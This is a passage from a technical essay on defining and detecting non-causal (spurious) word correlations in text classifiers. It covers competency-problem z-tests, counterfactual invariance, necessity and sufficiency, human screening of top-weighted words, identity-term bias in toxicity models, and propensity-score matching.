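An analyst has to decide what makes a word causal before testing any words, because neither more data nor a different penalty will separate "movie" from "masterpiece". Researchers have not settled on a standard. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began with a close reading of 65 papers and found that very few defined "spurious" in causal terms. Most relied on practical judgements: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it does harm. These judgements can conflict over a single word. "Seagal" has nothing to do with what a review expresses, but it might predict ratings well on another site, and a person guessing the number of stars might use it.

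### The case against every single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. In any task that requires understanding language, they hold, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which knowing any single feature leaves all labels equally likely. With two labels, this means

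p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word i

Gardner and colleagues use the example of "amazing". The word correlates with positive labels in any ordinary collection of film reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that a classifier built only to sort film reviews should use the correlation. But they want to measure understanding, and a model that scores well by spotting "amazing" has learned how reviewers use the word, which is different from working out what a sentence means.

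They also explain why such correlations are so hard to avoid. In their simplified account of how people create data, a person draws examples from a balanced supply. Whenever the word turns up in a negative example, the person discards that example with probability r and draws again. For each positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share is

p = 1/(2 − r)

If a person discards 21% of the negative examples containing "amazing", 56% of the remaining examples with the word are positive. Priming, habit and social bias produce similar imbalances, though nobody builds datasets in quite this way. Collecting more examples does not reduce the imbalance, because p depends only on r, but it makes even a slight bias statistically significant once the dataset is large enough.

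To detect these imbalances, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ that would hold if the word were uninformative:

z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and a word occurs in 1,000 of them, 560 of which are positive. The word's positive share is 0.06 above the expected 0.5, and the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, so z = 3.8. An uninformative word would reach that value by chance about 7 times in 100,000. With the same 56% share, z would be 1.2 if the word occurred in 100 reviews and 12 if it occurred in 10,000.

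In a large vocabulary, some words will reach a high z by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the significance level by the number of words they test. For 28,000 words and a level of 0.01, the cut-off is about 5.0, so the word with z = 3.8 falls short. With 56% of its reviews positive, it would have to occur in about 1,700 reviews to reach the cut-off.

The z-value ranks words differently from the coefficient because the z-value grows with word frequency. A word with 12 positive reviews out of 16 has z = 2.0, well below the common word's 3.8. But if each word were the only one in its model, the rarer word would have a coefficient of about 1.10 and the common one about 0.24.

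Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). They found far more informative words than earlier studies had, including "for" and "to", which had the highest z-values for the neutral label. To see whether models learn these correlations, they tested a neural network trained on SNLI on single-word inputs. The predicted probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z-values for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the network uses the same words in a sentence.

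Researchers still use the test to compare benchmarks. *ToMATO* (2025), a multiple-choice benchmark on reasoning about other people's mental states, reports that 1.16% of the words in its answer options are correlated with the option being right or wrong, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three similar benchmarks. It used a cut-off of 1.96 in either direction, and close to 5% of common but uninformative words would pass that by chance. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting biased words.

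If a dataset satisfied the competency criterion exactly, logistic regression without a penalty would give every word a coefficient of zero. The criterion therefore cannot be used to separate causal from non-causal words in a list of coefficients. Under it, nonzero coefficients for "masterpiece" and "Spielberg" are both signs that the dataset falls short of the ideal.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object that the ideal is insufficient and undesirable. They give four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could still memorize the word pairs, and it would then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing word pairs too would remove that shortcut, but balancing every combination of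 words would leave nothing to learn. They also argue that readers need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because most texts leave out much of the context. By the same reasoning, taking "amazing" as praise until something suggests otherwise is part of knowing English.

Dodge and Smith, who co-wrote *Competency Problems*, later applied its claim more narrowly. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023), they and Serrano used it only for natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, where they considered it relatively uncontroversial. In both tasks the label depends on how two texts relate, so a word such as "nobody" should be weak evidence for any label on its own. Yet in the SNLI training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs. Serrano, Dodge and Smith reweighted the training examples to make thousands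 of words less informative, but still found strong evidence of the old biases in models trained on the reweighted data. The reweighting had strengthened the association between some word pairs and the labels. The argument for treating all words as uninformative is much weaker for sentiment, where some words do express the label.

### A toy grammar where correlation and causation come apart

Eisenstein replied to the competency argument with a small artificial language. Every sentence consists of a dish ("the pizza" or "the sushi"), a linking verb ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("great" or "awful"). The label is the sentiment, which depends only on the verb and the adjective. Switching either one to its opposite always changes the label.

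The grammar first samples a dish and a sentiment. Pizza with praise and sushi with criticism each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. The grammar then samples words to express the sentiment. A positive sentence uses "was great" with probability β₊ and "wasn't awful" otherwise. A negative sentence uses "was awful" with probability β₋ and "wasn't great" otherwise.

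Each kind of word is uninformative on its own only under a particular condition. The percentages below are for α = 0.6, β₊ = 0.95 and β₋ = 0.75.

| Word | Positive share of sentences with it | Uninformative only if | Effect of switching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 80% | α = 0 | None |
| "wasn't" | 17% | β₊ = β₋ | Reverses the label |
| "great" | 79% | β₊ = 1 − β₋ | Reverses the label |

"Pizza" and "great" predict the label almost equally well, though only "great" affects it. A causal word can also be uncorrelated with the label. If β₊ and β₋ are both 0.8, "wasn't" occurs in 20% of positive sentences and 20% of negative ones, so it doesn't help predict the label. Yet replacing it with "was" would reverse the label of every sentence that contains it.

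All three conditions hold only when α is 0 and both βs are 0.5. Writers would then have to negate half of what they wrote, which nobody does. A larger grammar would add more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects almost every word in real text to correlate with the label. He thinks Gardner and colleagues attribute too much of this correlation to biased annotators, when ordinary habits of negation are enough to produce it.

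He recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which correlate with the label even though changing them would not change it. Their correlations are also the least likely to hold for other reviewers. Another group may well prefer sushi, but it is very unlikely to use "great" as an insult.

This criterion requires knowing the causal structure beforehand. Eisenstein could write it down for three-part sentences, but he doubts that anyone can do so for a whole language, and concludes that any useful definition of "spurious" must rely on knowledge of the subject. The criterion also puts "wasn't" and "great" in the same class, although only "great" has a sentiment of its own.

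### Predictions that ignore an irrelevant attribute

Veitch and colleagues apply the same idea to a classifier's predictions. The analyst names an attribute Z that should not matter, such as the gender of the person a sentence is about. If X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z equal to z, a classifier f is counterfactually invariant when

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

In an example from Feder and colleagues, a classifier infers diagnoses from medical records that several hospitals wrote in different styles. Its prediction for a patient should be the same as it would be if another hospital had written up the same condition.

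In a bag-of-words model, replacing "Spielberg" with "Seagal" changes the score by the difference between their coefficients. If the director's name affects no other words, invariance to it requires all directors' names to have the same coefficient, which need not be zero. If every review named exactly one director, a coefficient of 0.5 for each name would give the same predictions as coefficients of zero and an intercept 0.5 higher.

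Testing directly whether a classifier is invariant to an attribute requires rewritten texts, which are often unavailable. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out a condition that an invariant classifier's predictions must satisfy in ordinary data, which depends on the causal direction. When the label influences the text, as a diagnosis influences a medical record, the predictions must be independent of the attribute, such as the hospital, among patients with the same diagnosis. When the text influences the label, as in content moderation, the predictions must be independent of the attribute across all texts.

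Applying the wrong condition can make a classifier less accurate. Suppose 60% of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 20% at another. A perfect classifier would predict pneumonia at those same rates, which satisfies the condition for diagnoses but violates the one for content moderation. Forcing the two rates to match would introduce errors. Even satisfying the right condition does not prove invariance, because a classifier that responds to the attribute can satisfy it too.

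Invariance works well when the analyst can say exactly what should not matter, but it doesn't help decide what that is. It can also be unclear how the text should be rewritten. Feder and colleagues point out that changing American to British English clearly turns "colors" into "colours", but whether it should turn "congress" into "parliament" depends on whether locale affects content as well as spelling. They also doubt that even a fluent writer could turn a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else the same.

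### "Titanic" and "not"

Invariance is the wrong goal for a word like "not", which a classifier has to use. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers have applied the word "spurious" to two very different kinds of feature. A film title such as "Titanic" is irrelevant to the sentiment of a review. "Not" matters, but its effect depends on the words around it. To separate the two, they borrow a pair of measures from the theory of causation:

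- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the word and the label would lose the label if another suitable word took the word's place.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither the word nor the label would gain the label if someone put the word in.

In natural language inference, if 100 contradictions have "not" in the second sentence and replacing the word ends the contradiction in 80 of them, the probability of necessity is 0.8. One such replacement changes "A woman is not asleep" to "A woman is now asleep". The probability of sufficiency is calculated from pairs without "not", for example 50 entailments and 50 neutral pairs. Inserting "not" turns the entailments into contradictions, but the neutral pairs usually stay neutral, because a sentence about a woman sleeping on a train doesn't settle whether or not she is going to work. The probability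 of sufficiency is then about 0.5.

For "Titanic" and a positive review, both probabilities are close to zero. They are not exactly zero, because a reviewer can praise a film by calling it as good as *Titanic*. "Not" can also be unnecessary, for example in a remark whose anger already contradicts the first sentence. Both probabilities are averages over such contexts.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that, taken strictly, this definition makes nearly every word spurious to some degree, because context can change any word's effect. That brings them close to the competency view, but they conclude instead that a model should ignore a word that is neither necessary nor sufficient and use a necessary word together with its context.

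The probability of necessity is less informative for long texts, such as whole reviews, than for single sentences. If a review contains ten favourable words, replacing any one of them will probably leave it positive, so each word looks unnecessary even though together they make the review positive.

Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction with RoBERTa-large, a neural network, on another collection of inference pairs. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of a quarter of the examples so that 90% of those examples were neutral. Their necessary feature was the word overlap between the two sentences. If both sentences say that the actor paid the doctor, changing "paid" to "liked" in the second reduces the overlap, and the first sentence usually no longer entails the second.

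In one experiment, the researchers split the examples by whether they had a feature, balanced the labels within each group, then trained on one group and tested on the other. For "!!", performance was similar across the groups. But networks trained on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. The researchers suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. A pair with high overlap may require only knowing that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms, while one with low overlap may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

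In another experiment, they erased the traces of each feature from the network's internal representation. Erasing overlap lowered accuracy considerably, but erasing "!!" barely affected it. These results support treating irrelevant and necessary features differently, although the irrelevant feature ("!!") was artificial and the necessary one (overlap) was a property of a sentence pair, not a word.

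Tests of the finished model can also be misleading when a feature is necessary. When the first sentence of a high-overlap pair did not imply the second, the network was right 93.6% of the time on pairs from the original collection but only 56.2% of the time on HANS, a test set built to be difficult. HANS also requires understanding constructions that were rare in training, such as the passive voice, so the lower score does not show how much the network relies on overlap alone.

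Later work does not always distinguish the two kinds of feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks word pairs by their association with the contradiction label and treats the negations it finds as artifacts of the data. The people who wrote the sentences probably overused negation as an easy way to contradict something, so part of the correlation is an artifact, but the rest reflects what negation means. As Joshi and colleagues note, the two sources often operate together, so a single coefficient for "not" can reflect both.

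### Whether the text or the label came first

Calling a word necessary or sufficient for a label assumes that changing the word could change the label. This is possible when a rater labels a finished text, but not when the reviewer has already given the star rating. In that case, "terrible" is no more necessary or sufficient for one star than "Titanic" is.

An analyst can still compare ratings with and without a word while adjusting for the rest of the review, and will usually find a difference. Suppose "wonderful" occurs in 20% of favourable reviews and 2% of unfavourable ones, whatever else they contain. If the rest of a review puts the chance of a favourable opinion at 50%, finding "wonderful" raises it to 91% and not finding it lowers it to 45%, an adjusted difference of 46 percentage points. If the rest of the review puts the chance at 95%, the difference is only about 6 points. The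 word has no effect on the rating in either case. The differences measure how much evidence the word gives a well-informed reader who is guessing the rating, and that depends on how much evidence the rest of the review provides.

When opinions cause texts, we can instead ask, as Eisenstein suggests, whether a feature of the text would change if the label did. A reviewer who had disliked the same film would probably not have written "wonderful" but would still have named Spielberg. This separates words that express the opinion from words that identify the film, without implying that either kind causes the star rating. Feder and colleagues describe a test for classifiers based on the same comparison, in which someone changes the label and whatever in the text depends on it, while keeping all other influences on the text the same. A classifier that relies only on words like "Spielberg" cannot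 label both versions correctly, because those words don't change.

The analyst therefore needs to know how the labels arose. In the doctoral thesis *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, Jin (2024) classifies common tasks by whether the text or the label came first. One chapter lists review sentiment among the tasks where the label came first. The chapter on sentiment, which is also the study by Lyu and colleagues, instead treats the order as varying from review to review and tries to infer it.

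A program scores the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5. For a review with star rating y, the method then computes two distances:

λ₁ = |y − average of all the scores|
λ₂ = |y − average of the peak and the last score|

The peak is the score furthest from the neutral value of 3. A smaller λ₁ counts as a sign that the text came first, and a smaller λ₂ as a sign that the star rating came first, because people tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end (the peak-end rule). The method applies only to reviews with at least five sentences.

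One of the thesis's examples shows how much the result can depend on the score of a single sentence. A four-star review of a casino restaurant has the sentence scores 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. Their average is 3.91, so λ₁ is 0.09. The peak and the last score average 3.14, so λ₂ is 0.87, and the method concludes that the text came first. But in the last sentence the reviewer praises the dipping sauce by advising diners to ask for two because one won't be enough, and the program scored this as a complaint. If that sentence had scored 4.5, the distances λ₁ and λ₂ would be 0.49 and 0.59, and the two explanations would fit almost equally well.

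Jin offers indirect support from language models predicting the stars of 1,000 Yelp reviews. On reviews classified as stars-first, GPT-4 scored 62.6 with an ordinary prompt and 76.8 with a prompt explaining that the reviewer had chosen the stars first. (The score, F1, combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.) On text-first reviews, however, it scored 54.2 with the matching prompt and 58.6 with the mismatched one. If the method had identified the order correctly, the matching prompt should have helped in both groups. The stars-first prompt may simply have been better.

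The direction of causation also has consequences that researchers can check without asking the writers. If the text caused the label, extra texts without labels should do little to improve a classifier, because how people write carries no information about how raters will judge the text. If the label caused the text, extra texts can help. Jin tested this with English sentences and encrypted versions of them. Extra unlabelled data improved predictions by 38 points on a standard translation score when predicting the cause from its effect, but by only 2 to 4 points when predicting the effect from its cause. A survey of more than 100 published results fitted the same pattern. This evidence supports the general principle, but researchers cannot use it to determine the order of events behind a particular review.

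Different words can predict different labels for the same kind of text. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026), an audit of datasets about psychological stress, distinguishes labels that people assigned from labels produced automatically, for example from a reported diagnosis or from membership of an online community. Membership exists before any particular post, so no word in the post causes it, but the community's vocabulary can reveal it. On the human-labeled data, adding the words themselves to a classifier that used features of writing style made it perform worse. A word list from one kind of label may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

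### Matching the criterion to the purpose

The competency criterion is the right one for building a test of language understanding, because a model can use any word that predicts the label to get the answer without understanding the text. The z-test finds those words quickly and requires no causal assumptions. The criterion does not help decide which words on a list of coefficients express a judgement, since "amazing" and "Spielberg" both fail it.

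To decide whether a word causes the label, the analyst should ask how the label would be expected to change if another word replaced it, and should state whose label it is. Wang and Culotta used this criterion for sentences, and it suits data that raters have labeled. Necessity and sufficiency add detail where context matters, and an analyst who has only existing texts can estimate them by comparing similar texts. For star ratings, it is more accurate to ask whether the same reviewer would still have used the word had they formed the opposite opinion.

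Some classifiers must not respond to a particular attribute, such as a patient's hospital or a person's gender. Invariance is the appropriate criterion for them, even if it lowers accuracy on the original data. This criterion applies to the finished classifier. Inspecting one word's coefficient is not enough because other words may reveal the same attribute.

If the aim is accuracy on texts from a new source, a causal criterion is only a rough guide. Feder and colleagues observe that "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, although it is a real criticism of both. Its coefficient can therefore be wrong for a new product category even though the word is causal. Non-causal correlations can also be stable. In Bell and Wang's example, the tides and the brightness of the night sky both follow the moon, so either can help predict the other as long as the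 moon keeps its orbit. The only way to find out whether a word's correlation will last is to test it on texts from other sources.

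## Screening the top words by hand

The easiest way to apply a criterion is to have people label the words by hand. The analyst fits the classifier, selects every word whose coefficient exceeds a chosen threshold in absolute value, and asks two people to mark each word as causal or non-causal under a written rule. How often the two agree shows whether people can follow the rule consistently.

In their first study, Wang and Culotta did this for sentences from film reviews, Kindle reviews and Wikipedia discussion pages, and for tweets. They counted a word as causal if a person would expect it to decide a sentence's label, other things being equal. In the toxicity data, the annotators considered only words that pointed towards the toxic label, which partly explains why they labeled fewer of the words on those lists.

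| Texts | Threshold | Words above it | Words labeled | Non-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.0 | 366 | 264 | 90 (34%) |
| Kindle reviews | 1.0 | 270 | 219 | 119 (54%) |
| Toxic comments | 1.0 | 329 | 113 | 40 (35%) |
| Toxic tweets | 0.7 | 341 | 117 | 72 (62%) |

Between a third and three-fifths of the labeled words were therefore non-causal. These shares are rough, because Wang and Culotta do not explain how they chose which words to label. In the film list, 102 of the 366 words were unlabeled, so the non-causal share of the full list could be from 25% to 52%.

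The two annotators gave the same answer for 96% of the words. If each had marked a third of the words as non-causal at random, they would have agreed on about 56%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be (0.96 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements arose because the annotators differed in their knowledge of slang and abbreviations.

In Wang and Culotta's second study, two students labeled the words after a round of training to resolve disagreements, and again agreed on 96%. They judged 65 of 231 top words causal for full film reviews, 80 of 198 for film sentences and 76 of 194 for Kindle sentences. The threshold was 0.4 for the full reviews and 1.0 for the sentences. For film sentences, the non-causal share was 60%, compared with 34% in the first study at the same threshold, so high agreement within one study doesn't guarantee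 a similar share in another. The two studies used different collections of film reviews, and the annotators may also have applied the rule more strictly the second time.

The subject of the reviews can matter even more. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge the 50 most important words for a neural network on each of three collections. The workers judged 2% of the words non-causal for film sentences, 18% for restaurant reviews and 78% for reviews of kitchen products. These figures come from a different type of model, but they suggest being more suspicious of a list from product reviews than of one from film reviews.

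### Kinds of non-causal word

Names are the easiest kind to recognize. Besides "spielberg" and "seagal", the film list in Wang and Culotta's first study included "mike" and "benigni", the surname of the actor and director Roberto Benigni. In the kitchen reviews, Wang and colleagues found brands such as "Pyrex", "Cuisinart" and "Zojirushi". The list for toxic tweets included a less obvious name, "edkrassen", which looks like part of a username.

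Other words describe a genre or topic. The annotators marked "animated", "cinema", "culture" and "russian" as non-causal for films, and "boy", "girl" and "mother" for Kindle books. Examples from restaurant reviews were "burgers" and "patio". The boundary of this group is unclear, since the crowd workers also marked "ambiance" and "tastes" as non-causal, although both name things a restaurant can do well or badly.

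"Free" describes an attribute of the product. It had a negative coefficient in Kindle reviews, although most people would expect readers to like getting a book for nothing. When a coefficient's sign contradicts a word's ordinary meaning, the analyst should look at the texts that contain the word.

Everyday words with no sentiment can also rank highly. In Paul's doctor reviews, "told" was the word most strongly associated with the label, and "said" came fifth. "And" came third in the film reviews, and "money" came second in the product reviews, behind "waste". Paul ranked the words with a chi-squared test, which scores each word separately, so a logistic regression might have given some of them less weight.

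Words with almost the same meaning, such as "film" and "movie", can have different coefficients because different people use them. Hand screening would probably have missed this pair because the coefficient of "movie" was below every threshold that Wang and Culotta used. To catch such words, an analyst could rank words by the size of the coefficient times the share of texts that contain the word.

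### Names of social groups in toxicity data

In toxicity data, the names of social groups need the most attention. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, counted such names in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. "Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share of the training comments was toxic, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. A logistic regression with "gay" as its only feature would then give the word a coefficient of about +2.6, multiplying the odds of a toxic label by 13.

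Early versions of the neural networks Dixon and colleagues trained gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". But not every group's name was associated with toxicity. "Feminist" was as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic ones.

The same problem appears in the coefficients of a linear model. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fitted a bag-of-words logistic regression to 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Annotators had labeled 2,027 of them as hateful. Among the words with the largest weights, they found 25 that identify a group, including "muslim", "jewish", "women", "black", "white" and "gay".

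To measure the harm, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained these words and assumed that none was hate speech, apart from quotations. The classifier flagged 24% of the articles. When the researchers removed the 25 words from the model, it flagged 10%, so more than half of the false alarms had depended on those words. The model also became worse at detecting real hate speech.

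In an older example, *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) trained a logistic regression on sequences of one to four characters from 16,914 tweets. Of the 20 strongest features for racism, 19 were pieces of "Islam" or "Muslim", such as "isla", "slam" and "musl". Waseem and Hovy had found the tweets partly by searching for phrases such as "islam terrorism", and all 1,972 racist tweets came from nine users. The coefficients may therefore reflect the search terms and those users' habits as much as racist language in general.

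The harm also shows up in error rates. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) used comments from a discussion platform. Some 14.9% of the comments that mentioned a group were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. Their logistic regression had a false positive rate of 3% for comments that mentioned a group and 1% for the rest.

More advanced systems still have this problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They found that the services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also wrongly flagged replies that challenged hate speech and missed hateful messages in coded language.

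Marking a group name as non-causal is harder than marking "Spielberg". Many definitions of hate speech require an attack on a protected group. If "Muslims should all leave" became "Tourists should all leave", a rater might still find the sentence rude but no longer call it hate speech. By the replacement criterion, the group name matters in that sentence, although it doesn't make an ordinary news report hateful. In this respect, it resembles "not". A "toxic" label covers rudeness in general and depends less on the target, so annotators can more safely mark group names as non-causal for toxicity than for hate speech.

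### Using a sentiment lexicon instead

An analyst could avoid the labeling by using a sentiment lexicon, a ready-made list of positive and negative words. Wang and Culotta tested this by combining two published lexicons into a list of 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative words. They trained classifiers that could use only those words.

These classifiers scored 0.776 on film reviews, 0.636 on Kindle reviews, 0.592 on toxic comments and 0.881 on toxic tweets, out of 1. Classifiers from which Wang and Culotta had removed the words most likely to be non-causal scored about 0.05 to 0.2 higher.

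One reason is that each subject has its own terms of criticism. "Typo" is a complaint in a review of a Kindle book, but the lexicon did not include it. Toxicity also differs from negative sentiment, since "unhappy" is negative but not toxic, and a toxic comment can use positive words. A lexicon also gives each word a fixed sentiment, which fails for words like "joke" whose sentiment depends on context. Hand screening can fix the first two problems because the annotators know the subject and the label, but it can't fix the third because they also give each word a single mark.

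The comparison also measures only how well the classifiers labeled texts, not how often the lexicon and the annotators agreed about individual words. A lexicon could still be useful for a first pass, with people checking the top words it lacks.

### What a yes-or-no mark leaves out

Some of the marks depend on the sentence the annotator imagines. In the Kindle data, the annotator marked "halfway" and "returned" as causal, presumably because people write that they gave up halfway or returned the book. But a reviewer may write that the plot improves halfway through, or that a favourite character has returned.

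Showing annotators the word in use reduces this problem. Wang and colleagues gave three crowd workers several sentences containing each word and asked whether the word determined the sentiment in most of them. The workers' answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement. For 25 words, the researchers also compared judgements based on five sentences with judgements based on every sentence containing the word. The two matched for 21 of the 25 words (84%). Wang and colleagues concluded that five sentences were enough, but an analyst who cares about particular words may find four mismatches in 25 too many. They also acknowledge that the judgement can be subjective and depend on context.

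Annotators can also misjudge words they don't know, which matters especially for dialects. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained logistic regressions on words and short phrases from labeled tweets. One classifier labeled 17% of tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets in Standard American English. Some of the gap could come from real differences in how often people used offensive words. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. Annotators who don't speak the dialect may mark its ordinary words as causal and leave the bias in place.

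Marking words as causal or non-causal also doesn't measure the size of their effects. Annotators would probably mark both "masterpiece" and "decent" as causal, although replacing "masterpiece" would change many more labels. The marks don't show why a non-causal word has weight, either. An annotator would mark both the confounded "Spielberg" and the suppressor "horror" as non-causal.

The procedure also misses causal words below the threshold. When the annotators in Wang and Culotta's second study searched the entire vocabulary, they found 282 causal words for full film reviews, 285 for film sentences and 264 for Kindle sentences. Only 23% to 29% of these had been among the top words. Hand screening is therefore better for finding doubtful words among the top words than for finding all the causal words.

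Researchers still use human labels to score automatic methods. Wang and Culotta trained and tested a word classifier on their human labels, and Wang and colleagues tested their method against crowd workers' answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports how many of its top 10, 20 and 50 suspect words human annotators confirmed. Such a score measures agreement with people's judgement of a word, so it cannot show that a method is more accurate than the annotators. For example, the labels from Wang and Culotta's classifier differed from the human labels for "unique" and "ages" in film reviews, and both differences counted as classifier errors. "Unique" is usually praise, but it can also be a polite word for strange. Finding out how much it affects the label requires comparing sentences that contain it with similar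 sentences that don't.

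## Comparing similar texts with and without the word

In a method statisticians call matching, the analyst pairs each text that contains the word with a similar text that doesn't, and compares their labels. If the paired texts are alike in everything else that influences the label, the average difference between their labels estimates the word's treatment effect. No text has an exact match, so the result depends on how the analyst measures similarity.

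### Matching on the chance of containing a word

Paul measured similarity with the propensity score, the probability that a text contains a given word, estimated from its other words:

P(w | d − {w})

Here w is the word under study and d is the set of words in the text. Paul fitted a separate logistic regression for each word to estimate this probability. In restaurant reviews, words such as "fries" raise the score for "drive-thru". Pairing reviews with similar scores therefore tends to pair fast-food reviews with each other, even though the model has no information about the type of restaurant. The procedure then has four steps:

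1. Sort the reviews into 100 bins by their propensity score, with one bin for scores from 0.50 to 0.51, for example.
2. Take a review that contains the word and look in its bin for reviews that don't. If there are none, search outwards through the neighbouring bins. Pick one review at random from the first bin that has any.
3. Accept the pair only if the two scores differ by less than a set limit, called the caliper. Neither review can then join another pair.
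4. After going through all the reviews with the word, test whether the labels differ systematically within the pairs.

This kind of matching is "greedy", because each review takes the best partner still available even if a later review needs that partner more.

In the invented counts for 2,000 restaurant reviews, 22% of reviews with "drive-thru" were positive, compared with 60% of those without it, a gap of 37 percentage points, although the word had no effect. If "burger" is the only other word in the model, the propensity score is 0.45 for reviews that mention burgers and 0.11 for the rest. Matching on these scores gives 520 pairs and cuts the gap to about 19 points. If the other words identified the type of restaurant perfectly, the gap would be zero, as the coefficient was in the model with a marker for fast food.

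Paul applied the procedure to 20,000 reviews of doctors, 50,000 of films and 100,000 of products, and used half of each collection for training. He dropped words that occurred in less than 0.5% of the reviews, which left between 2,343 and 3,124 words per collection. Each word needed its own propensity model, which Paul names as a drawback. He suggests matching on a direct measure of similarity between documents instead.

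### "Said" in reviews of doctors

"Said" had the fifth-strongest association with the label in the doctor reviews, because patients used it when complaining about office staff. Matching should compare such complaints with similar complaints that don't contain the word. After matching, "said" fell to tenth place. Paul prints four of the matched pairs, summarized here with their propensity scores and labels:

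| Review with "said" | Matched review without "said" |
|---|---|
| 0.80, negative: a doctor dismissed a patient's side effects | 0.79, negative: an office refused to see a patient without earlier records |
| 0.63, negative: a wait of more than two hours | 0.50, positive: a receptionist found an appointment for the next day |
| 0.20, positive: a doctor who often runs late but is warm | 0.20, negative: a week of trips to the pharmacy for a prescription |
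| 0.06, negative: a late doctor who broke promises | 0.06, negative: rude staff and an absent doctor |

The reviews with high scores mostly concern appointments, waiting and records, the context Paul wanted to hold fixed. But the two reviews in the third pair have almost the same score and little else in common, because the score reduces all the other words to one number, and different words can produce the same number.

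King and Nielsen (2019) explain in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* that matching on propensity scores imitates a trial that assigns treatments by coin flips, in which differences between patients cancel out only on average. Other matching methods imitate a trial that sorts similar patients into blocks and then randomizes within each block. These methods usually balance the treated and untreated groups better, even when they discard the same number of observations. King and Nielsen also found that once the groups are well balanced, discarding more pairs because their scores differ is close to discarding pairs at random, which makes the balance worse. Their criticism applies to matching and does not necessarily extend to other uses of propensity scores, such as weighting.

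Tenth place is still very high in a list of 2,422 words. The remaining association could mean that the pairs still differ in the patients' complaints. It could also mean that "said" signals displeasure even among reviews about the same problem, since patients may quote a doctor mainly when they object to what the doctor said.

### How close the scores have to be

A wider caliper keeps more pairs but leaves more confounding. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* (Austin, 2011) cites calculations for a simple case with one continuous confounder linearly related to the outcome. A caliper of 0.2 standard deviations removed 99% of the bias, one of 0.6 removed 89% and one of 1.0 removed 74%. Analysts commonly use 0.2 standard deviations of the score's log-odds, according to *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* (2026).

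Paul tried calipers of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations of the score itself, as well as no limit, and recommended 2.0. He chose the caliper by how well a sentiment classifier performed using the top-ranked words. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* advises choosing it by checking whether the matched groups have similar characteristics. The two approaches can lead to different calipers, because words that still rank highly due to confounding can help a classifier as long as the confounding persists in the test data. To find out whether a word is causal, it is therefore better to compare the matched groups, for example by checking whether "receptionist" is equally common in reviews with and without "said".

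A narrow caliper can leave many reviews without a match. If nearly every review that mentions "steven" also mentions "spielberg", most reviews with "spielberg" have a propensity score close to 1 and no suitable partner. Discarding them avoids bad comparisons, but the estimate then applies only to the unusual reviews that remain.

The pairs also depend on the order in which the program processes the reviews, and Paul's program made a random choice within each bin. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* (2025) examines how this order can affect the estimate from a single dataset. A simple precaution is to repeat the matching with several random orders and check whether the word keeps roughly the same rank.

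### McNemar's test and the formula in the paper

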